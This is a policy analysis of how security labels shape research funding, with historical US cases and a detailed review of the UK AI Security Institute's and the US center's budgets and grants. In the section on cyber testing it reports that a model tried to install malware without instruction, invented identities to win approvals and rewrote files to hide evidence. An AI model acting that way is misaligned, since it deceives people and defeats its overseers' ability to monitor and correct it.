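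NIAID also applied the biodefence label broadly, spending the money on more than 50 organisms, including influenza, drug-resistant tuberculosis and several causes of food poisoning. Some of the diseases that critics said were being neglected therefore benefited from the programme, and NIAID's spending on tuberculosis of all kinds doubled between 2000 and 2004. This increase doesn't refute the critics' letter, because the signatories were worried about basic research and NIAID was putting more emphasis on developing drugs and vaccines.

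Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez, Veloso and colleagues later studied the field's output in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States* (*PNAS*, 2010). The two laws restricted who could handle dangerous pathogens and how, and many scientists had feared that the rules would drive people out of the field. The researchers counted papers, authors and collaborations on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. As a control, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that the rules didn't cover.

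The restricted fields grew on most measures. More people published more papers, new authors joined, and a few privileged institutions did not come to dominate. But authors came and went faster than in the control field, and each million dollars of research funding produced between a fifth and a half as many papers as before. If it produced a third as many, for example, a field would need $30 million to produce the papers that $10 million used to fund.

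The security rules probably explain some of that loss, since guards, background checks and paperwork cost money. But a large, sudden increase in funding could cause a similar loss without any rules, because new laboratories take years to produce results and a vaccine programme may produce few papers. The control field had neither the rules nor the increase, so the comparison can't show how much of the loss each one caused.

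### Grants to states and aid to allies

Outside research, the biggest change was in who received the money. After 2001 the federal government gave states grants to prepare for terrorism. *Terrorism and Pork-Barrel Spending* (Coats, Karahan and Tollison, 2006) compared the grants with measures of each state's political weight and exposure to attack. Political weight predicted the grants better than exposure did.

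Congress had openly written much of this into the formula. The USA PATRIOT Act guaranteed each state at least 0.75% of the pool, whatever its size or risk, and at first the government shared out most of the rest by population. With a pool of $1 billion, the minimum would give each state $7.5 million, which is $15 each for Wyoming's half a million people and about 40 cents each for New York's 19 million. Sharing the remaining $600 million by population would add roughly $2 a head everywhere. In total, Wyoming would get about $17 a head and New York, which terrorists had attacked, about $2.50.

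A defender could answer that every state needs some basic equipment and that a separate programme gave extra money to high-risk cities. Congress seems to have accepted part of the criticism, because it halved the guaranteed minimum in 2007. Wyoming has as many Senate votes as New York, so a security programme that needs the Senate's approval is likely to start out with its money spread thinly across the states.

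Fleck and Kilby (2010), in *Changing Aid Regimes?*, studied American aid budgets from 1955 to 2006 and the aid given to 119 countries. Like the rest of the aid literature, they used a regression to estimate how far aid followed recipients' need and how far it followed the donor's interests. They found that the War on Terror raised total aid by more than the budget figures alone suggest. Among the countries that regularly received American aid, need had less influence on allocation than before.

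Poor countries can lose priority in this sense and still get more money. If aid to a poor country rises from $6 to $7 a head while aid to a better-off ally rises from $3 to $6, the poor country gets more than before, but its advantage over the ally shrinks from $3 to $1. Both a government defending the change and its critics would have a figure to quote. Other causes are also possible, because the Bush administration introduced large aid programmes in the same years, including one for HIV.

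### Defence money that attracts private money

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) found that government spending on defence research led companies to spend more of their own money on research, rather than replacing what they would have spent anyway. The study used data on industries in rich countries and on individual French companies. Governments may favour industries that are about to grow, which would make public money look more effective than it is. To avoid this, the researchers used changes in defence research spending, which depend more on wars and politics than on an industry's commercial prospects.

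A 10% rise in government-funded research led companies to raise their own research spending by about 4.3%. In an industry where the government spends $10 million and companies spend $50 million, an extra $1 million of public money would bring in roughly $2.2 million of private money. Employment of researchers also rose, so the extra money didn't simply go on higher wages. Productivity improved as well.

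This is good news for anyone who wants more research, but it doesn't show that the extra research serves a particular public purpose. A company that wins a contract to protect model weights may spend its own money on selling the same protection to banks. That would count as a success in the study and might reduce theft, but it would add nothing to research on misaligned behaviour. Most of the industries in the data made physical products such as aircraft and electronics. AI developers already spend so much of their own money that a small government programme may not change their plans.

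### Which effects recur

The cases can be sorted by the five parts of an allocation pattern.

| Part | What the label did | Where it did something else |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Raised budgets for physics, biodefence and foreign aid | Mansfield and Coburn added conditions and no money |
| Topics | Favoured work with a stated security use | Particle physics grew; biodefence money paid for food-poisoning research |
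| Recipients | Favoured small states in homeland security grants and gave need less weight in aid | Anthrax and Ebola research spread to more organisations |
| Timing | Brought a fast rise after a shock, and little or no fall soon afterwards | Physics eventually fell sharply; Congress dropped Coburn's condition within a year |
| Disclosure | Made restricted research more expensive per paper | Scientists still published more papers on anthrax and Ebola |

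The most consistent effect is that spending rises after a shock, provided that the label comes with new money. Money also tends to move towards topics with an obvious security use, though researchers and officials soon find ways to fit older interests under the label. The evidence that unlabelled work loses money in absolute terms is much weaker. NIAID's budget is evidence against that claim, and Forman's critics and supporters could agree that physics as a whole gained funding.

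How the label affects who gets the money depends on who hands it out. A legislature spread it across states, while diplomats moved it towards useful governments. These cases show no sign that secrecy inevitably follows the label, but researchers can only count published papers, so they would miss any anthrax research that the government had moved into classified laboratories. All of the single-country cases are American, and other governments may behave differently.

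Analysts of AI safety spending should look at amounts as well as shares. If an institute's budget rises from £50 million to £80 million and the share spent on research into misaligned behaviour falls from 30% to 20%, that research still gets £1 million more than before. The government has not cut misalignment research in this case, but the analyst should ask why the other £29 million of the increase went elsewhere.

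### When the threat is real

Governments usually apply a security label in response to a real threat. The anthrax letters killed people, and Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was close to having missiles that could reach America. If spending rises after such an event, the government may be responding appropriately to need. Calling the increase a distortion requires separating the effect of the label from the effect of the threat.

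One way to estimate the label's effect is to compare spending on problems that threaten the public about equally, only some of which carry the label. NIAID's figures allow a rough comparison. It listed eight common food- and water-borne infections and said that biodefence money accounted for much of their funding growth. Between 2000 and 2004, funding for each of these grew faster than funding for any of seven other groups of infections it listed, only some of which had received biodefence money. The increases ranged from 122% (harmful strains of *E. coli*) to 617% (*Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning) in the first list, and from 40% (malaria) to 105% (tuberculosis) in the second.

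Malaria was killing around a million people a year and *Campylobacter* seldom kills anyone, so natural harm can't explain that ranking. But some of these infections pose a security threat. In 1984 members of a religious group in Oregon made 751 people ill by putting salmonella on restaurant salad bars. Malaria is hard to use that way, and few Americans catch it in the United States. The percentages may also mislead, because a field that starts with little money can grow sixfold on a modest sum, and NIAID gave no dollar amounts for the individual infections. A proper comparison would need those amounts and an independent estimate of the harm each infection could do, naturally and in an attack.

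The other check is whether spending rose before the evidence for it appeared. Biodefence spending passes this check. The anthrax letters were sent in 2001, expert panels began setting research priorities in February 2002, and most of the money followed in fiscal 2003. If Congress had approved the same increase in the summer of 2001, the attacks could not have been the reason, though warnings of an attack might have been.

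Another test is whether spending responds when the evidence changes again. According to Kevles, the Korean War raised American research spending permanently, although the fighting lasted only three years. That doesn't prove waste, because the Cold War continued. In the anthrax case, the FBI concluded in 2010 that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, though a panel of outside scientists later said that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't prove it. If the FBI was right, the threat had come from inside the field that received the money, and giving more people access to dangerous pathogens would carry its own risk. A programme driven by need would have taken that into account, for example by spending more on supervising its own laboratories.

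### AI and cyber-attacks

AI safety funding now faces the same difficulty. According to the UK institute's measurements, AI systems became much better at carrying out cyber-attacks in 2025 and 2026. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, said that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete tasks normally requiring a human expert with ten years' experience. A government that moved money into cyber research after seeing those results would have a good reason to do so.

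The dates limit how much this explains. The UK institute added "Security" to its name in February 2025, before it had most of these results. Officials may have expected the rise, as many researchers did, and the new name didn't necessarily change how the institute spent its money. But if an institute had decided in early 2025 to double its share of cyber work, it couldn't justify that decision with a test it ran in the autumn. An analyst would need to see what the institute knew at the time, perhaps from internal forecasts or papers sent to ministers. The threat is a much stronger explanation for decisions made in 2026, because the evidence was available by then.

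In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, tests of cyber capabilities scored about as high as tests for deception and oversight of AI agents. Of the three, cyber fits most easily under a security label. If a funder gave cyber tests several times as much as either of the others in 2025, the need measured by the survey wouldn't explain the gap. Differences in cost might, since realistic cyber tests need a lot of computing power and skilled staff. The experts also answered before most of the measured rise.

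A rise in cyber capability also makes misaligned behaviour more dangerous. A system that can break into a company's servers is a threat if a criminal uses it or if it pursues something its developers didn't intend. The attack on Hugging Face showed that a developer's own model can be the attacker. The rise is therefore a good reason to spend more on cyber defence, but not to take that money from research on controlling AI systems.

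One weakness of these measurements as a test of need is that the UK institute produced them itself. The institute has a budget to defend, much as NIAID did in 2005, and a finding that cyber capability is rising supports a request for more money to study it. There is no particular reason to think the results are wrong, but an analyst should check whether universities, companies and testers in other countries find a similar rise, and whether they would have spent the next £10 million on studying it.

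## United Kingdom: from safety institute to security institute

The UK institute is the best funded of the national institutes, and in February 2025 it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. That makes it a natural first place to check whether governments use AI safety money for strategic ends. This section compares what ministers said the institute was for at each date with the five parts of the allocation pattern.

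### Three purposes in two years

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government set aside an initial £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Ministers wanted it to help Britain build and adopt safe AI, develop national capabilities and stay competitive. The stated purpose included strategic interest from the start. Judged by that announcement alone, a British-built model for the civil service would be a proper use of the money.

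The emphasis soon moved to risk. According to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, the institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak how fast AI was advancing. When he turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November, the government wanted it to explore every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to people losing control of AI. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, some critics thought it would slow innovation or repeat work the companies were already doing. Before it was renamed, the institute still described its subject as "a wide spectrum of AI risks" in *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*.

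Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the risks the institute would now concentrate on: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

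Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Hogarth's claim has some support, since GCHQ's director sat on the taskforce's advisory board in 2023. But the institute dropped one subject and set up a team for another, so its work did change.

The Munich announcement didn't mention misaligned behaviour or loss of control, though a broad reading of "the most serious risks posed by the technology" could include both. Less than three weeks later, in the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, Hogarth called alignment and human oversight two of the key open questions in technical AI safety. The institute had evidently kept both subjects, even though ministers left them out of a speech to a security audience.

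Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, objected that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. The case for keeping it is that a biased system for screening benefit claims can harm thousands of people even if nobody attacks it and it uses no advanced model. A defender of the cut could answer that Britain already has regulators for discrimination and data protection, but hardly anyone outside the institute who can test whether a model helps with nerve agents. That division of labour is reasonable if the regulators have the technical staff to do their part. The announcement didn't say who would take over the work on bias.

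### A flat budget, then a rise

The Munich announcement included no new money for the institute. Four months later, the spending review gave it £240 million, or £60 million a year, from an AI package that, according to Highways Magazine, covers the financial years 2026–27 to 2029–30.

The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year, and Mint's *AI oversight* gives the same figure. That is about $88 million, almost nine times the US center's $10 million appropriation, or almost six times the roughly $15 million that Transformer counts by including the center's loan. If the £66 million was the budget before the spending review took effect, and the £240 million covers everything the institute does, its yearly funding was due to fall by about 9% before inflation. But the two figures may cover different things, so it's safer to call the budget flat.

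The Indian Express gives a total of £360 million in government money, which must cover several years.

So the security label didn't suddenly increase funding, though it did for American biodefence after the anthrax letters. If officials chose the new name to get a bigger budget, it took a long time to work.

In October 2026, HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say over how many years. Spread evenly over three years, the money would raise the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million, and over four years to £90 million.

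The Treasury announced the institute's £120 million as part of a £415 million set of security measures. The rest was £165 million for defence against biological threats, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in the country's computer systems, and £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield". The same plan included a separate £120 million for Sovereign AI, the government's programme for backing British AI companies.

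The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the 2026 funding rise with security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the preceding months. It also mentions that governments and companies had shut down websites on 22 October, after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The Treasury published its plan two days later, probably too soon for the PHP flaws to have affected the sum, but the summer's security incidents came early enough. The 2026 rise fits the stated purpose reasonably well in level and timing, though a government that wanted stronger cyber defence for its own sake would have acted at the same time.

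The timing of the renaming fits a political explanation better than a response to the institute's research, since its strongest results on cyber capability came later. The change came days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration at an AI summit in Paris, and a few weeks after Donald Trump, a critic of AI safety rules, returned to office. Ministers also liked to have something to announce at summits. Sunak launched the institute at Bletchley Park, the first grant programme dates from the Seoul summit, and new backers for the largest programme were announced on the last day of the summit in India. These dates reflect when governments wanted good news, which may be months after they decided to spend the money.

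### What the grants paid for

Most of the institute's money pays for its own staff and testing. This spending is harder to follow than the grants because the institute's profile lists seven examples of research areas but doesn't break down the budget by area.

| Programme | Announced | Money | Size of grant | Who could lead a project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | May 2024 | Up to £8.5 million, starting with £4 million | Up to £200,000 | UK organisations |
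| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | Universities and non-profits worldwide |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | Over £15 million, later £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million | Researchers worldwide |

The first programme predates the renaming. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* presented it as a way to learn how society could adapt to AI. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported initial funding of £4 million, and C2D3's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* mentioned plans for later rounds with larger awards. According to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, applicants were to hear the results at the end of January 2025, about two weeks before Kyle spoke in Munich.

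The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* names all 20 winners, so anyone can sort them by topic. The count below uses each project's title and the institute's short summaries, and puts the project where its main danger comes from:

- **Deliberate attack or misuse:** somebody attacks an AI system or uses one to do harm.
- **Behaviour of AI systems:** the danger lies in how AI agents decide or interact.
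- **Failure in use:** a system fails, or people oversee it badly, in a particular workplace, industry or public service.
- **Privacy and information:** the project deals with personal data or the reliability of content, and the title doesn't show whether anyone means harm.

| Main source of danger | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Failure in use | 10 | Language models in clinics; AI agents in judges' decisions; high-hazard industries |
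| Behaviour of AI systems | 5 | Cooperation among AI agents; how AI should handle hard choices |
| Privacy and information | 3 | Working out where someone took a photo; AI in smart wearables |
| Deliberate attack or misuse | 2 | Disinformation during security incidents; confidential computing |

Some of these choices are debatable. One title was too vague to place with confidence and went into the largest group. The institute lists two projects, on AI agents in operating systems and in telecom networks, under securing infrastructure, but they are counted here as projects on agents' behaviour. If those two and all three privacy and information projects were moved to the last row, that row would hold seven of the 20 projects. Attack and misuse therefore made up 10% to 35% of the projects, and most of the money went elsewhere under either count.

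None of the 20 titles mentions bias, so the institute seems to have done little work on it in this programme even before ministers removed it from the brief. The subjects in the largest group, such as training union workers to recognise the risks of AI, were more exposed to the change. Kyle's list didn't include them, although the institute still counts "societal resilience" among its research areas.

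After the renaming, the institute spent much more on misaligned behaviour. It launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025. Proposals had to address one of two questions set out in the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger "our collective security", and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Researchers call these problems control and alignment, respectively. The institute had described an old subject in security terms, much as American scientists once did in their project descriptions.

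Because of that rule, all 60 of the project's awards count as work on the behaviour of AI systems. This relies on the funder's own classification, which fits some projects more loosely than others. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the awards. One goes to LawZero, a non-profit building an AI system that checks hypotheses and has as little agency as possible. Another funds research that uses the economics of rules and incentives to study how to control AI systems. The third funds a new method of training models whose results follow a known probability distribution, so that developers could predict them better. If the method works, it could help make models safer, but it could also simply be a better way to train them. The institute links to a full list of winners, so others could sort all 60 by the rule above and count how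 many resemble the third.

The difference in funding is too large for such cases to reverse. The five earlier projects on the behaviour of AI systems could have received at most £200,000 each, or £1 million in total, compared with £27 million for the Alignment Project.

This comparison is incomplete because the AI Security Institute's page on the Challenge Fund sets out the terms but names no winners. The fund's announcement stressed national security, but the official call, the UK government's *AISI Challenge Fund*, described the scope as "broadly constructed" and open to any work on safe AI development. Even if the whole £5 million went to work on cyber-attacks and misuse, the Alignment Project would still account for 84% of the two funds combined. After the institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, the topics of its grants moved closer to its original purpose.

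### How much of the £27 million is British?

Much of the Alignment Project's money came from outside the British government, so the project's growth is weaker evidence about the government's own spending than it looks. The first £15 million included contributions from Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Canadian public bodies and several philanthropies. Another £12 million came in February 2026, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* attributes £5.6 million of it to OpenAI. The other new backers included Microsoft and the Australian institute, and none was a British public body.

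Neither announcement gives the British government's share. The government did not pay all of the first £15 million, but even if it had, and had added nothing later, it would have supplied 56% of the £27 million total. If it paid £8 million, its share would be 30%. The government therefore deserves credit for choosing the subject and running the programme, but not for spending £27 million on it. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) discussed the companies' contributions alongside questions about Britain's digital sovereignty, since the institute also tests those companies' models.

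Still, this was a large fund for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared the opening sum with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the biggest philanthropic funder of such work, had spent on technical alignment and oversight the year before. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.) Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said at the launch that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough" compared with progress in AI itself. The journalist Tom Quinn later asked whether even the enlarged fund could keep pace with the industry.

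Ministers had an economic reason for backing it. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said that alignment research tackled it directly. On this argument, public safety and economic growth require the same spending. The two goals would conflict if alignment research found a reason to delay a profitable product, but so far nobody has had to choose between them.

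A more immediate test is whether the funding lasts. In February 2026 the government promised a second round of grants for that summer. By August the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expected to run other academic grants. In the first round the institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, leaving at least 41 teams with unfunded proposals that it had thought worth developing.

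The institute may have a good reason for the pause, since it offers each project an expert from its own staff, and 60 projects take up a lot of experts' time. It may also want to see results before paying for more. But judged by need alone, 2026 would be an odd year to skip, because AI agents attacked real companies during tests that year, and in November the institute warned the Prime Minister about loss of control.

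### Foreign winners and intelligence partners

The institute's grant rules became more open to foreign researchers after the renaming, whereas you might expect an arm of the security services to favour British teams and defence companies. A UK organisation had to lead each of the Systemic Safety Grants, but the two later funds accepted lead researchers from abroad. The Alignment Project's winners came from eight countries, and the three featured projects are based in Canada and the United States.

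The selection criteria didn't favour national advantage either. Staff assessed Alignment Project proposals for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, then expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full applications. Foreign grants benefit Britain, for example by building good relations with leading researchers, but a government that mainly wanted to keep the results for itself wouldn't pay Stanford to publish them.

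Payment rules also affect who can apply. The Challenge Fund normally paid only at the end of a project, after the institute had approved a final report. A small non-profit may be unable to wait a year for £200,000, as a university can. According to the AI Security Institute timetable, the Alignment Project paid monthly in arrears, which was easier for small teams.

There is also a possible conflict of interest, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio advises the Alignment Project and founded LawZero, which won one of its grants. The AI Security Institute says the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus, and its account of the selection mentions reviewers and a board but no advisers. Bengio is among the world's most respected AI researchers, so LawZero may well have won on merit. The institute could remove the doubt by stating whether he withdrew from any discussion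 of the grant.

The institute's ties to the intelligence services give more support to the security reading. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was GCHQ's chief AI officer. In October 2026 the head of MI5, the domestic security service, said that MI5, GCHQ and the foreign intelligence service MI6 were "working closely" with the institute, according to Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). He wanted Britain to keep a "capability edge" over those who mean it harm, and he announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre within MI5.

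Ministers have also valued the institute for the influence it brings. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech she gave as Technology Secretary, Kendall (2026) said that Britain needed to be an "indispensable partner" to gain leverage, and cited the institute's work on AI security as one of the country's strengths. She also rejected calls to pause AI as a betrayal of British talent and interests. A minister with that view will find it easier to fund research that makes AI safer to use than research on whether to stop developing it.

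But the director doesn't choose the subjects alone. Irving and the research director, Chris Summerfield, come from AI laboratories and academia, and the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. The security services' interests also overlap with the public's. If the institute helps MI5 catch a terrorist who uses AI to plan an attack, the money has served its purpose. The MI5 chief also acknowledged that people have no historical experience of facing something that can out-think them, a concern closer to losing control of AI than to ordinary espionage.

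Spending classed as cyber testing can also produce evidence about misaligned behaviour. Eastern Eye describes a cyber test in which Anthropic's Mythos model, without specific instructions to do so, tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to hide the evidence. Researchers stopped the test after about an hour.

The institute's partners and leadership show that the government wants security benefits from it, but the grants show that the government hasn't made it give up its other work to provide them. At least where recipients are publicly listed, the evidence suggests that the money goes to its stated purpose.

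### What the institute publishes

The institute's disclosure is mixed. It publishes many of its test results, including some that embarrass AI companies. The Indian Express reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and that it released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. It publishes applicant numbers and winners' names for only two of its three grant programmes.

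The institute keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. Some of that secrecy protects the public, but outsiders can't tell how much of the rest protects the state's advantage or the companies' reputations. One remedy would be a yearly list of unpublished studies that gives only each study's general topic, its cost and the reason for withholding it.

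It is also unclear how ministers judge the institute's success. When the House of Commons science committee asked how the department would measure progress, Kendall (2025) listed indicators for growth, public services, skills and trust in technology, and included a section on Sovereign AI, but didn't mention the institute. The committee had asked about the whole department, so the omission doesn't prove neglect, but a published target for AI safety would have fitted easily among the others.

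### Money outside the institute

Britain also funds related work through other bodies with different purposes. The most openly strategic is the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government launched in November 2024 with £8.22 million. Nick Marsh quotes the government's promise that the laboratory would help Britain stay ahead in a "new AI arms race". It was to study AI's effect on national security, including how AI could help intelligence agencies collect and analyse information.

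Its founding partners included GCHQ, the defence laboratory and the AI Safety Institute. The institute was working with the intelligence services before it changed its name, which supports Hogarth's account. Spending at the laboratory they founded matches its stated purpose if it improves national security. It would be wrong to count that spending as funding for research on misaligned behaviour, or to accuse the government of misdirecting it when it pays for other work.

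Safeguarded AI is closest to the public purpose. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, gave this programme £59 million, more than twice the Alignment Project's total from all sources. It aims to let people use powerful AI in critical systems with a mathematical guarantee that the systems stay within set limits. For a power grid, experts would first write a precise model of the grid and a list of things that must never happen, such as overloading a line. An AI system would then propose a way of running the grid, with a proof that it stays within those limits. A simpler program, which people can trust because it is small enough to check, would verify the proof.

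The guarantee holds only if the model of the grid is accurate. If the experts forgot to include that cables sag in hot weather, a line could fail even though the proof was valid. Open-ended tasks, such as giving advice, are much harder to model than a grid.

ARIA's programme directors choose their own projects, and the law lets ministers direct the agency only on grounds of national security. Ministers therefore have little chance to steer the safety work towards electoral or industrial ends. The same law exempts ARIA from freedom of information requests, so outsiders depend on what it decides to publish. ARIA also serves industrial aims. In her 2026 speech, Kendall announced £100 million for its computing programme, partly to help British start-ups test new AI hardware.

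Ministers put the most direct pressure on the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. In 2024 it had won £100 million in public money over five years, and it worked on health and the environment as well as defence. In July 2025, Kyle told its chair in a letter that defence and national security should be its core work and that its leadership should reflect this. He added that the government might review its longer-term funding the following year. Staff warned that the institute could collapse if the government withdrew the money, and its chief executive resigned in September.

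Kyle had a case, because the Turing Institute had been criticised for spreading itself across too many projects and already had a respected defence programme. But he was changing the purpose of the 2024 grant after it had been awarded, and he could use the next grant as leverage. An auditor would therefore have to compare the Turing Institute's 2026 spending with both the 2024 grant and Kyle's letter. The Turing Institute had also written guidance for the public sector on AI ethics and safety. If the move to defence displaced such work, the loss wouldn't appear in any count of AI safety grants, because nobody had funded it as AI safety.

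## United States: a small center inside a large security and technology budget

The US center changed its name much as the UK institute did, but its funding, unlike the institute's, has stayed flat. Congress has given it $10 million a year since fiscal 2024, under a Democratic and then a Republican president. Over the same years, the government gave it more to do, and officials called AI a national-security priority. Whether the government was following its stated purpose or its strategic interest, it should have raised the sum, so the flat funding is hard to explain.

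### One center, three names

The Biden administration founded the center in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to the Associated Press, the leading AI companies voluntarily agreed at the time to promote "safe, secure, and transparent development" and to share details of their models with the center. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants more money for the center, describes the center's new mandate as more focused on national-security risks and foreign developments. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the attention to security but said that lawmakers still had to give the center "sufficient resources and authority". In July, President Trump's AI Action Plan added many tasks, including watching AI progress abroad and shaping international standards.

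By April 2026 the stated purpose was also openly commercial. In its fiscal 2027 budget request, the administration wanted the center to help secure America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing. About $11 million of the new money would pay for testing American and foreign systems for their abilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. Another $5 million would pay for researching and publishing evaluations of leading models, and for "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

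The center's daily work seems to have changed less than the language used to describe it. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer in July 2026 that it was still testing and studying leading models as it had under Biden. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. Some of its security work is also older than the 2025 renaming. The government had already intended the center's loan from the Technology Modernization Fund to help it measure models' "dual-use capabilities", those with both civilian and military uses.

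Whether the center's topics match its purpose depends on which year's purpose you use. Tests of Chinese models and of help with cyber-attacks match the purpose of 2025 and 2026. They also match part of the 2023 purpose, since a model can be dangerous wherever it comes from. Misaligned behaviour is the topic that best fits the center's original name, but neither the committee's summary of the 2027 request nor the focus areas NIST published in March 2026 include it. The center may still study it under Christiano, but no published budget line would show that.

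### Ten million dollars, three years running

Congress actively decided the center's funding in only two of the three appropriations. In March 2024, under Biden, NIST asked for another $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, according to a coalition letter published by Public Knowledge (2025). Congress passed a stopgap law for fiscal 2025 instead of a normal budget. The law extended the previous year's arrangements through September, so the center got its second $10 million more or less by default.

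For fiscal 2026, Congress set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million for the center. Federal Budget IQ quotes this wording from the statement that accompanied the law. The $55 million is therefore a minimum, although some summaries describe it as a maximum.

The Trump administration then asked for far more. Its 2027 request would raise the center's budget to $27 million by the committee's count, or $28 million according to two NIST officials in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The officials seem to have reached the higher figure by crediting the center with the whole $17 million increase requested for NIST's AI work, including about $950,000 for adjusting the existing budget.

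Under the same request, NIST's total funding would fall by 54%, or by 28% excluding the one-off projects that members of Congress added in 2026. NIST's work on quantum technology and biotechnology would also shrink. The administration singled out the center for an increase, so it probably isn't trying to starve it of money.

### What the job would cost

Whether $10 million is too little depends on what the center has to do. The Institute for Progress listed the center's tasks from the Action Plan and Lutnick's announcement. It then estimated how many people each task would take, at a cost of about $350,000 per person per year, including salary and other expenses.

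| Work | Estimated cost per year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running the tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards, working with industry | $10.2 million |

These come to $52 million. The think tank then added managers and support staff, plus 10% for overheads. To that total it added 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing, which brought the estimate to $84 million. Dividing $84 million by (1.10 × 1.18) gives about $65 million for staff, or roughly 185 people. A smaller center that ran only basic tests would cost $26 million, close to what the administration requested.

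The estimate is rough. The Institute for Progress calls it "at least" $84 million in its summary and "up to" $84 million in its appendix. It used the UK institute's staffing as a guide, so the total is unsurprisingly close to the British budget of about $88 million. The estimate includes less than $6 million for computing, which may be too little for long, realistic tests of AI agents.

The estimate also covers the tasks the government chose, and an outside panel might have chosen others, but this makes it a fair way to judge the government by its own goals. In fiscal 2026 Congress provided about an eighth of the estimated cost, or less than a fifth counting the loan. Even if the true cost is half the estimate, the money falls well short of what the stated purpose requires.

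### Did budget ceilings hold it down?

H.R. 9363 would put the center into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved the bill on 25 June 2026, with the authorization still at $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" before withdrawing his $100 million amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

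There are two accounts of why the larger figure failed, and both could be true. Obernolte told the committee that nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer's sources pointed to a House procedural rule that stops bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The ceiling for the center was $20 million. The chairman, Brian Babin, may have had that rule in mind when he said he supported a higher level but didn't want to "undermine future progress on the bill".

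The rule can explain why the bill stopped at $20 million, but not why the center gets $10 million, because the appropriators who set the ceiling also decide the appropriation. They do work within a total, which for the House bill that funds the Commerce and Justice departments, NASA and the NSF is $77.3 billion for fiscal 2027, $670 million less than the year before, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*. More money for the center has to come from something else in that bill, but another $90 million would be about 0.12% of it.

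NIST's budget is stronger evidence against this explanation. For fiscal 2026, Congress put $663 million into NIST's accounts for earmarks, which are projects requested by individual members. Raising the center's budget from $10 million to $84 million would have taken about 11% of that. For fiscal 2027, the House version would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by 14% but still set aside $275 million for earmarks. A small team that tests software probably doesn't have a member of Congress fighting for it, as a new research building does.

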